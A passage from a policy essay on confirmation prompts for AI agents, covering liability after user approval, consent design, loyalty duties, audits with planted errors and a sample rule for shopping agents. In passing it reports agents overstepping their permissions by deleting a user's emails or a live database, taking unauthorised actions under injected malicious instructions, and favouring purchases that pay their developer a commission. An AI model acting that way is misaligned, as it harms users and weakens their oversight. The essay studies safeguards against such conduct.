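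No comparable figures appear to be public for agents that shop, book travel or manage health care. Companies such as Alipay presumably know how often customers refuse payments an agent proposes, and how often they later dispute payments they approved. Refusal rates alone would have the same weakness as Claude Code's approval rate, but disputed payments would give at least a rough idea of what customers missed.

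## Legal analysis of who pays after an approval and what could be required instead

When a customer disputes something an agent bought, a log entry showing that the customer tapped "approve" can determine who bears the loss. Even if a confirmation step catches few mistakes, it may move the cost of the remaining ones from the firm to the user.

### One wrong ticket under payment law

Suppose the Lisbon agent spends €280 on a non-refundable ticket for the 13th, although the traveller asked for the 12th. The airline sold exactly what the agent ordered, so it has no obvious reason to return the money. The traveller can try to recover it from the card company, the bank or the agent's developer.

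Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. But use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit. Someone who gives an agent a card number and tells it to book a flight has probably given it at least apparent authority, so they might have to pay for a ticket they never approved. Congress wrote the rule for human card users, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks existing rules on unauthorised transactions offer only partial analogies for what agents do.

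In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. If the payer denies consenting, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment, and its own record of this isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The provider generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But the traveller who tapped "approve" on a prompt showing €280 and the airline's name consented to that payment, even though the date was wrong.

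| | No approval of this ticket | Recorded approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US credit card | Traveller probably pays, though the law is unclear | Traveller almost certainly pays |
| EU or UK payment | Provider refunds, unless it can prove that an earlier permission covered the purchase | Traveller almost certainly gets no refund from the provider |

So the tap matters more in Europe, where the traveller starts from a stronger position.

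Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's automated system can sometimes undo the transaction, but only if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. A seller that adds a confirmation page takes away this right, even from buyers who don't read the page. It is unclear whether the rule protects a buyer whose own AI agent made the mistake.

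A confirmation prompt can leave users worse off even if it prevents some mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of €280 payments are wrong and the firm bears the loss when the user hasn't approved the payment. Mistakes then cost the firm an average of €5.60 per payment and the user nothing. If a prompt catches 14 percent of these mistakes but each approval shifts the loss to the user, the average loss falls to €4.82, and the user bears all of it. The user is therefore worse off unless the prompt catches every mistake or the firm passes on its savings through lower prices.

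Lawmakers can require companies to cover a loss even when the user approved the action that caused it. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a bank transfer, even though the victims approved the payment. That rule covers fraud and not an agent's mistakes, but the same approach could work for both.

### Blaming the nearest person

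*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators. They had relied on a light that showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a confusing situation that automation had given them little practice with.

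A traveller who approves a prompt with a misleading green tick is in a similar position to the plant's operators. But Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced. The pilots did make serious errors, and a traveller who ignores a clearly displayed date arguably deserves some of the blame too.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable because officials can point to a person who is supposed to catch the errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit the justification and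 evidence for public review.

The comparison is a little weaker because governments often use such algorithms on people who had no say, whereas the Lisbon traveller chose the agent and can drop it. But a developer could still release an agent that often overreaches and answer every complaint by pointing out that the user confirms each action. A confirmation mandate without a test of the catch rate would be open to both of Green's objections.

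### How websites shaped the cookie banner

Cookie banners show what firms can do with a choice the law makes them offer. EU law requires websites to get consent before storing most tracking cookies on a visitor's device, and since 2018 that consent has had to meet the General Data Protection Regulation's stricter standard. In principle this is a confirmation step, since the tracking must wait for an answer.

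*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined consent banners from the five most popular suppliers on 680 leading UK websites. Only 11.8 percent met minimal legal conditions, such as having no pre-ticked boxes and making refusal as easy as acceptance. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

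Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different cookie banners on a German shopping website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1 percent of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if privacy were the default. So a site could get almost any answer it wanted to the same legal question by changing the banner's design.

Some websites have recorded consent that visitors never gave. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) found 141 websites that registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 that registered it after the visitor had refused. A court should at least ask who kept an agent's log before treating it as proof of approval.

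Enforcement did change cookie banners. At the end of 2021, the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It also threatened further penalties of €100,000 a day. Google began adding a "reject all" button in Europe a few months later. The privacy group noyb had less power, but after it sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies in 2021, they fixed 42 percent of the violations within about a month. By its count, 82 percent of the companies were still breaking the law in some way.

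The authorities needed more than three years to get this far, and they succeeded mostly on the number of clicks, which anyone can check from outside. This does not show that people now understand what they accept.

Websites earned money from tracking, so they had an unusually strong reason to want users to say "yes". A developer that charges a subscription has less to gain from a bad purchase and may lose a customer over it. A developer that takes a commission on each sale has much the same incentive as the websites.

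### The case for requiring confirmation

A mandate could protect users by making a missing approval count against the firm. If purchases above a certain amount were unauthorised unless the user had confirmed them, the traveller could get a refund by pointing to the missing record. The EU's order-button rule already works in a similar way. A clear record would also help honest sellers, who can't easily tell whether an agent had permission to buy. It would settle when an agent's order binds its user, which US law leaves open.

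People may also have a right to make certain decisions themselves, even if they are bad at catching errors. Many clinical trial participants misunderstand what they sign, yet few people think doctors should enrol patients without asking. Someone might reasonably want the final say over signing a lease, sending a message to an estranged parent or telling a stranger where they live. They may refuse because they have changed their mind, and a catch rate wouldn't measure that benefit of asking because the agent made no mistake.

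Competition gives a further reason for a mandate. Buyers can easily see which agent interrupts less, but not which one overreaches more. A developer that keeps its confirmation prompts may lose customers to one that drops them, even if many users would prefer the safer product. Some firms have already made automated review their default. A legal minimum would let cautious firms keep asking without a competitive disadvantage.

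A mandate could keep human approval in place even where a program does better, as automated review did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A developer that had to ask a person anyway would have less reason to pay for good automated review, especially if the approval also shifted the loss away from the developer. Legislators are slow to correct such mistakes. The EU adopted its current payment directive in 2015 and was still replacing it at the end of 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, changed Claude Code's default about 18 months after releasing the product.

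Automated review can replace only part of a confirmation step. It may catch a wrong date in a booking, but it can't consent for the user or detect that a traveller no longer wants to go. The case for a human decision is therefore stronger for personal choices than for technical commands that few users can judge.

### Duties of loyalty and care

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, relies mainly on duties for agents rather than confirmation prompts. It is still before a Senate committee. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would let users send registered agents into large online platforms through a separate interface. The agents, and in effect their providers, would have to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, act with ordinary care and skill, and keep records of what they do.

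The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would bar users from waiving these duties by contract or "by any form of user consent". So a provider could hardly defend a disloyal purchase by showing that the user had tapped "approve".

This addresses a harm that a prompt usually can't. Suppose the Lisbon agent picks a €180 hotel over an equally good one at €140 because the first pays the agent's developer a commission. The prompt gives the right name, dates and price, so the traveller has no reason to refuse. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), argues that disclosure in general has this problem, because consumers may never see the options an agent rejected or how it chose. They also need the time, attention and skill to judge a conflict of interest, and an alternative if they dislike it.

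Genasci Smith and colleagues' main example is Amazon, whose shopping agent can buy from other websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. They note that customers aren't told how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, though they don't show that it steers people towards worse deals. They want developers and deployers to owe users a duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

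In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) objected to a similar proposal for social media companies. They doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while its profits depended on exploiting their data. The bill partly addresses this objection by banning agents from using personal data for advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the ban could push providers towards subscriptions.

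The bill would do less about an isolated honest mistake. A loyal agent can still book the 13th, and the June draft attributes agents' violations to their provider only when they form a pattern or practice. The draft leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill as introduced doesn't settle how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority. It also doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as some current products do. In any of these cases, a prompt could prevent the wrong booking if the traveller noticed the date.

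### What UK regulators expect of firms

The UK has so far relied on existing law. On 30 October 2026, its competition, finance, data protection and communications regulators published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how current rules apply to personal agents and how the four will work together.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives the most concrete advice in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It holds a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA also wants a human in the loop, but one who works for the business. The checking is then done by someone with training and time, rather than by a customer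 responding to a prompt on their phone.

Most of the guidance concerns agents that deal with a firm's customers, such as one that processes refunds. The CMA addressed personal agents more directly when Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. The CMA (2026) said that terms and conditions should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong, and Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA. Suppliers must also let users easily control what an agent can access and how much it can do alone.

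Consumer law of this kind can deal with exaggerated advertising, unfair terms and settings that are hard to find, and one change to Meta's terms protects every British user. However, the law rarely stops a particular purchase. The CMA encourages customers to check their approval settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, but checking them takes the same limited attention as answering a confirmation prompt.

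### Spending limits and cancellation periods

A spending limit protects users even while they are asleep. Australia's consumer regulator advises people to set one for agents, and the CARD Act's fee limits are a good precedent for protection that doesn't depend on the user's attention. If the Lisbon traveller sets a firm limit of €900, a malfunctioning agent can't spend €5,000, no matter how many prompts the traveller would have approved.

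The spending limit has to cover the total, because an agent limited to €100 per purchase could still make fifty purchases. Even a total limit doesn't prevent the agent from buying a €280 ticket for the wrong day within that limit, deleting a file or sending a private message to the wrong person. A confirmation prompt gives the user a chance to catch all of these errors, though the user may miss them.

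Cancellation periods give people more time to notice mistakes they missed when approving a purchase. Consumers in the EU and the UK can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, and since June 2026 EU traders have had to provide an online function for doing so. A traveller who approved the wrong suitcase could send it back, but flights and hotel bookings for specific dates are exempt. In the US, airlines must let customers who book at least a week before departure either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours.

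Sellers bear much of the cost of cancellations and may raise prices, particularly if agents start booking several options and cancelling most of them. Software can offer a similar chance to cancel more cheaply. An agent that moves a file to a recycling bin for 30 days, or holds an email for ten minutes, lets its user reverse the action without having to approve it first. But a cancellation period can't help once someone has read a private message, so a prompt beforehand has a clear advantage there.

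### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for certain losses even if it had taken reasonable care. If a user's approval were no defence, the developer in the earlier example would still face an average loss of €5.60 per payment before any checks. Automated review that stopped 89 percent of the mistakes would save it about €4.98 per payment, so it would have good reason to buy such a system. It would also have reason to improve the agent and to write prompts that people read. Users would get compensation for mistakes that neither they nor the automated review caught.

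The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers some of these losses. It applies to products, including software and AI, that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. People claiming compensation must prove that the product was defective, but not that the firm was negligent. The directive covers injury, damaged property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It could cover some deleted personal files, which payment law doesn't, but not the price of a wrong ticket, which is a purely financial loss. Courts can also reduce compensation when the user's own fault contributed to the damage, so a recorded approval might still count against the user.

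Broader strict liability would have drawbacks. Some users would become careless, or claim they had asked for the 12th when they had asked for the 13th, so reliable records of instructions would still be necessary. Developers might charge more or refuse risky tasks. Compensation is a poor remedy for a leaked address or a lost friendship, and a small developer may have no money to pay it.

Sometimes there is nobody to sue, because the Directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption could cover tools like the OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. An enforced stop before deletion may help users of such tools more than a right to compensation would.

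## Design features a mandate could require, and what each would cost

A regulator that requires confirmation steps must also decide when agents should ask and what the prompts should show. These choices can determine whether the mandate helps or harms the people it is meant to protect.

### When a prompt is worth showing

By the earlier formula, a prompt is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M*

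Here *p* is the share of unwanted actions, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from each unwanted action, *t* the cost of the user's time, *w* the share of good actions refused and *M* the cost of each wrong refusal.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, one in 1,000 is unwanted, and each unwanted action costs $200. Without confirmation prompts, the user loses an average of $20 a day. Each prompt takes 8 seconds of the user's time, which costs 4.4 cents at $20 an hour.

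If the agent asks before every action and the user catches 13.6 percent of the unwanted ones, the prompts save $2.72 a day but take up $4.44 worth of the user's time. If the agent asks only five times a day, about the actions responsible for 80 percent of the expected loss, and the user catches 60 percent of the unwanted ones, the prompts save $9.60 a day and take up 22 cents' worth of time.

Wrong refusals widen the gap. If the user refuses 5.9 percent of good actions and each refusal costs $1, the refusals cost $5.89 a day with 100 prompts and 29 cents with five. The average net result per day is then:

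| | Catch rate of 13.6% | Catch rate of 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 prompts | $7.62 loss | $1.66 gain |
| 5 well-chosen prompts | $1.66 gain | $9.09 gain |

The catch rates, the rate of wrong refusals and the 8 seconds come from the experiments by Anthropic and Yan. The other numbers are assumptions. The 60 percent catch rate is probably too high, because overreach was far more common in Yan's experiment than it would be here. But the five prompts would be worthwhile at any catch rate above about 3 percent.

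The 5.9 percent may also be too high for inattentive users, who probably refuse fewer good actions. But at the lower catch rate, asking every time would lose money even if nobody refused a good action.

The most important assumption is that someone can pick the right five actions. Five prompts chosen at random would cover only about 5 percent of the expected loss, and at the lower catch rate they would cost the user 38 cents a day more than they saved.

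An agent can also avoid some interruptions by finding the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information before it asks a person. The higher the cost of asking, the more failed searches the agent should tolerate before it asks. In one example, it should ask after three failures when the cost is 8 units and after six when the cost is 60. The model covers requests for information rather than approval, but the Lisbon agent could similarly check the calendar before asking the traveller about a date.

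### Asking less often

The simplest rule is to require confirmation only before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This removes most of the routine prompts that wear users out.

Requiring confirmation only for costly or irreversible actions is difficult because software has to recognise them. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to sort an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, based on the developers' descriptions. Its labels for the tools' main actions matched those of human judges for 90 of 100 tools it hadn't processed before. But when Yan simulated a rule that an agent must never take a certain type of action, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others.

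Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11 percent but raised the share of unnecessary prompts to 7 percent. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so errors might be rarer in ordinary use. But the test didn't include descriptions written to mislead the program.

A confirmation threshold, like a spending limit, needs a running total to catch many small purchases, but there is no equally simple total for private information that an agent reveals piece by piece.

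A cap on the number of prompts would protect users from approval fatigue. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17 to 5 percent during a session. At those rates, each of the five well-chosen prompts in the example would have a net benefit of about 44 cents early in the session and 6 cents later.

But the regulator would have to decide what happens when the agent reaches the cap on prompts. If later actions run without approval, an agent could use up its prompts on trivial matters before making a large payment, and an attacker might make it do so. If later actions are all blocked, the user could miss a cheap fare. Holding them and showing them in one list is probably safer, although people may not read a long list carefully.

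Claude Code uses confirmation prompts as a backup to automated review. If the review blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user.

Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one larger one, which users seem to take more seriously. Its main weakness is that the agent may depart from the plan. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, deals with this for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent can use and the most it can pay out in total. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits.

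Payroll is unusually predictable, so the director can set a tight limit. A traveller who sets a tight limit for a hotel may get a new prompt whenever prices rise, while a loose limit allows expensive mistakes. Plan approval should work best for details the user knows beforehand, such as the conference dates and the total budget.

### Making prompts easier to judge

Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents make it clearer whether a user can undo an action. Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that explaining an action's consequences helps people understand the action. People who saw the consequence and the facts behind it answered 82 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57 percent for people who saw a short description.

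The fuller prompts took twice as long, and people found them more demanding. At $20 an hour, five 33-second prompts a day would use up 92 cents of a user's time, and 100 would use up $18.44. So a regulator can ask for informative prompts only if it also keeps them rare. Even with the fullest prompts, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when a violation depended on several linked steps, the same number as with a plain log of the agent's actions.

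A user may be able to undo an action only until a certain time. For example, a hotel might allow free cancellation until Friday and charge the full price afterwards. A prompt that included the exact deadline would be more useful than one with only the words "you can cancel", which could make the traveller careless.

A mandate could also forbid an agent to write its own confirmation prompts, since they may repeat the agent's misunderstandings. In Hossain and colleagues' system, separate software records the actual file and recipient, and checks again if either changes after the user has reviewed them. A shopping prompt could take the date and price from the seller's order. Dynamic linking, a requirement in payment law, already ties an approval to an amount and a payee.

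But people then have to trust the record. In one set of tests, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 86 percent of violations that depended on earlier steps when it had complete records, but only 64 percent when some records were missing. A confident summary based on incomplete records could be worse than no summary, so the prompt should list what the software couldn't check.

To stop people from approving by reflex, a regulator could require an answer that takes some reading, such as typing the amount. IMDA suggests a stronger version for high-risk actions, which is a written justification. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Small hurdles helped people decide which programs to install, but doctors who had to respond to a warfarin alert did no better than those who could ignore one.

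Asking which day the traveller needs to arrive would be a better check than having them copy a figure. Software could compare the answer with the ticket and catch a wrong date even if the traveller never looked at the ticket. If answering took 20 seconds, it would use about 11 cents' worth of their time, which is little for a €280 purchase but far too much for a coffee.

### Undoing actions and enforcing stops

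When software can postpone or reverse an action, a delay with an undo button can replace the confirmation prompt. It takes almost no attention unless something looks wrong, so it can be worthwhile even if few people notice mistakes.

A chance to undo an action helps only if people notice in time. *Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018), a report for Australia's financial regulator, cites research on three-day periods in which customers could cancel a purchase. The firms surveyed said that very few customers canceled, although customers were twice as likely to do so if the firm had told them about the right aloud rather than only in writing. An agent should point out the undo button instead of hiding it in a list of past actions. A delay is also a poor choice for an urgent message or a fare that may disappear.

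None of these features helps if the agent can act without asking, as Summer Yue's did. For high-risk actions, IMDA advises developers to consider building limits into the surrounding software instead of relying on instructions to the model. Regulators should probably first require software that blocks these actions until the user confirms them.

Hossain and colleagues tested a related gate that blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs containing malicious instructions, one agent took an unauthorised action 52 times without the gate and six times with it. A second agent's total fell from 58 to seven. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of the 120 ordinary tasks. The gate also blocked actions it couldn't evaluate, so only 77 percent of ordinary tasks succeeded when records were incomplete.

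An enforced stop guarantees that the agent waits, but the user may still approve without reading. The stop must also cover every route to the same result, such as buying through a website when the payment app blocks the purchase. Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 permission systems they reviewed had predictable enforcement, which doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment, so the approach seems feasible. But the commercial agents they tried were closed to outside inspection, so a regulator would need access to check whether their stops work.

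### Fixed wording or a required result

A regulator could specify these features in detail, as the EU did with the order button. Firms would then know what to do, small ones could copy the standard design, and inspectors could check it quickly. But firms could follow the rule exactly and still defeat its purpose.

US law stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on debit card and cash machine transactions unless the customer had opted in. According to Willis and colleagues, many banks confused and harassed customers into opting in, especially those who had paid the fees before. In a survey they cite, more than half of account holders didn't know they had agreed. Yet the CARD Act's similar opt-in rule nearly eliminated over-limit fees on credit cards. The outcome may depend on how hard firms push customers to agree, which regulators can't easily control by specifying the form.

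Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud* describes the same problem in settlements with firms that have deceived customers. US agencies often dictate the design of a firm's website and sales process in great detail, but a firm can follow every requirement and keep deceiving people.

Laboratory tests can also make a design look better than it is. Willis and colleagues describe an experiment in which a new mortgage form helped people understand whether their interest rate could change, but not when the experimenter chatted idly with them. A confirmation prompt that works well in a lab might similarly fail when users are distracted, such as on a noisy train.

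In *Is time up for mandated disclosure?* (2019), the US law professor Willis proposes requiring a result instead, and compares this to limiting a factory's emissions rather than specifying its chimney's design. Firms would have to prove that a good proportion of their customers know the important costs, benefits and risks in time to act on them. Independent experts would regularly test a representative sample of each firm's actual customers, in what Willis calls a confusion audit. A confusion cap would limit the share of customers who could be confused.

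A firm could meet the cap however it liked, for example by sending a text message before an overdraft or by simplifying its prices. If it failed, it could face fines or lose the right to enforce terms its customers hadn't understood. US drug regulation offers a precedent. Before companies can sell certain medicines widely without a prescription, they must show that people who bought them in a trial understood the directions.

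CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015) adds that firms would pay for the tests and repeat them as conditions changed. According to a review of Willis's work in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, regulators could use the results to decide which firms to investigate or, more harshly, treat a missed target as unfair in itself.

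Willis and colleagues list five steps for setting up such a system, and each has a fairly close equivalent for AI agents:

| For a confusion cap | For confirmation steps |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the facts customers should know | Choose the errors users should catch, such as a wrong date |
| Define confusion | Define an unwanted action |
| Decide how many customers must understand | Limit how many unwanted actions go through |
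| Develop a way to test customers | Plant errors in prompts during normal use |
| Set rewards and penalties | Fine firms that fail, or require fewer prompts from those that do well |

Willis is not sure that understanding is always the right goal. People can make a good purchase without understanding it, and might prefer a regulator to check products for them. This is a good reason to let developers use automated review or prompts to meet a standard for agents.

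The UK's Consumer Duty already treats customers' understanding as an outcome that financial firms should achieve. The FCA reviewed firms' efforts in *Consumer understanding* (2026), and A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to consumer understanding outcome* (2026) lists weak evidence of testing among the problems the review found. A duty to achieve a result is therefore not enough to make firms measure it well, so a mandate for agents should also require testing.

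### Testing users with planted errors

Confirmation steps are easier to test than mortgages, because each planted error has a correct answer. If users consented in advance, an independent tester could occasionally plant an error in a real prompt, such as the wrong arrival date. Whatever the user tapped, the software would then reveal the test and ask again with the correct prompt.

Each test takes a little of the user's time. Tests could also make people assume that any strange prompt is only a test, which would be dangerous when the prompt is real. But telling people what they missed might make them more careful, as it seemed to do for programmers checking an agent's code.

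A large developer wouldn't need many tests. If 400 randomly chosen users each saw one planted error and 30 percent caught it, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had a million users, the other 999,600 would see no test.

A minimum catch rate alone would be a poor standard, because a more reliable agent gives its users less reason to pay attention. Suppose one agent gets 100 purchases in 10,000 wrong and its users catch 60 percent of the errors, while a better agent gets ten wrong and its users catch 14 percent. The first agent lets through 40 unwanted purchases and the second about nine, but only the first would meet a minimum catch rate of 50 percent.

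A better mandate would limit the number of unwanted actions that go through. A developer could then comply by improving the agent, the automated review or the prompts. Auditors couldn't measure this number with planted errors alone, because those don't show how often real errors occur. They would also need to sample completed actions and ask users whether they had wanted each one, which would miss mistakes the users never recognised.

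Firms should still publish catch rates, because a low rate shows that users would offer little protection if the agent became less reliable. *Performance-Based Consumer Law* argues that such monitoring can improve ordinary regulation even if firms' performance hardly changes. For example, if users rarely caught errors in prompts about data access, a regulator could replace those prompts with fixed limits on data access.

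### Gaming and small firms

A firm could raise its catch rate by making every prompt so alarming that users refuse almost everything. Testers should therefore also publish how often users refuse actions they should have approved.

Firms might also learn to recognise the tests. This happened under emissions rules, the model for Willis's proposal, when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. The independent tester, not the developer, should choose the errors and when they appear, and should compare the test prompts with those users normally see.

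A developer could also make its catch rate look better by steering users towards "always allow", since actions that need no prompt can't lower the rate. An audit should therefore include actions that ran under standing rules. Wang and colleagues warn that permissions tend to widen over time and rarely narrow again. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which they attribute to an overly broad setting that gave the agent access. Making standing rules expire would limit this widening, though people may renew them without much thought.

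Audits would be relatively expensive for small developers and less informative. With only 50 tests, the margin of error for a 30 percent catch rate would be about 13 percentage points. The FCA expects firms to test communications in proportion to their size and resources. Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that smaller firms can meet their obligations "without the need for complex processes or large teams".

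A regulator could let small developers use a standard confirmation prompt that it had tested, and require their own audits only once they had enough users. The standard prompt might work less well with some agents, but this would be much cheaper than testing every product. Even the smallest firms should have to block the action until the user confirms, because one badly designed agent can seriously harm each person who uses it.

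### A sample rule for a shopping agent

A rule for agents that buy things for consumers could combine fixed requirements with a performance standard. The numbers below are starting points for testing, since the evidence is not precise enough to settle them.

1. **When to ask.** The provider must obtain the user's approval before a purchase that costs more than €100 and has no right to a full refund for at least 24 hours, before any purchase above €300, and before any recurring payment. It must also ask before unapproved spending exceeds €300 in a week. Users may set lower limits.
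2. **Enforced stop.** Software separate from the AI model must hold the payment until the user approves it. No answer counts as a refusal. After a refusal, the agent may not make the same purchase by another route unless the user asks it to.
3. **Content.** The prompt must show the item, seller, total price, important dates and cancellation deadline, taken from the seller's order. Refusing must be as easy as approving. If any of these details change, the provider must ask again.
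4. **Plan approval.** One approval may cover several purchases if the user has set the dates and a maximum total. The software must block purchases outside those limits.
5. **Cap.** The agent may interrupt the user with at most five of these prompts a day. It must hold any further purchases and show them together when the user next opens the app.
6. **Standing rules.** Permission to buy without asking expires after 90 days and can't override clause 1. The user must be able to withdraw it in one step.
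7. **Testing.** A provider with more than 100,000 users must pay an independent tester to plant at least 400 errors each quarter and audit completed purchases. It must publish the catch rate, the rate of wrong refusals and the number of unwanted purchases per 10,000. The regulator sets a limit for the last of these. Smaller providers may use a prompt the regulator has tested.
8. **Effect of approval.** Approval does not remove the user's right to compensation from the provider for a purchase that contradicts a recorded instruction.

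Under this rule, the Lisbon traveller could approve a plan to arrive by the 12th and spend no more than €900. The software would then block the ticket for the 13th, even if the traveller never looked at the booking. If the traveller hadn't given a date, the agent would have to ask before buying the €280 ticket, and the traveller would have to notice the mistake. The rule wouldn't cover the email or the deleted calendar entry. A short delay before sending the email and a recycling bin for the calendar entry would work better than more prompts.

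The €100 threshold is the easiest number to check. A prompt before a €100 purchase is worthwhile only if at least one in about 130 such purchases is unwanted, assuming a catch rate of 13.6 percent and the costs of time and wrong refusals from the earlier example. If audits find that the agent makes far fewer mistakes than that, the regulator should raise the threshold.
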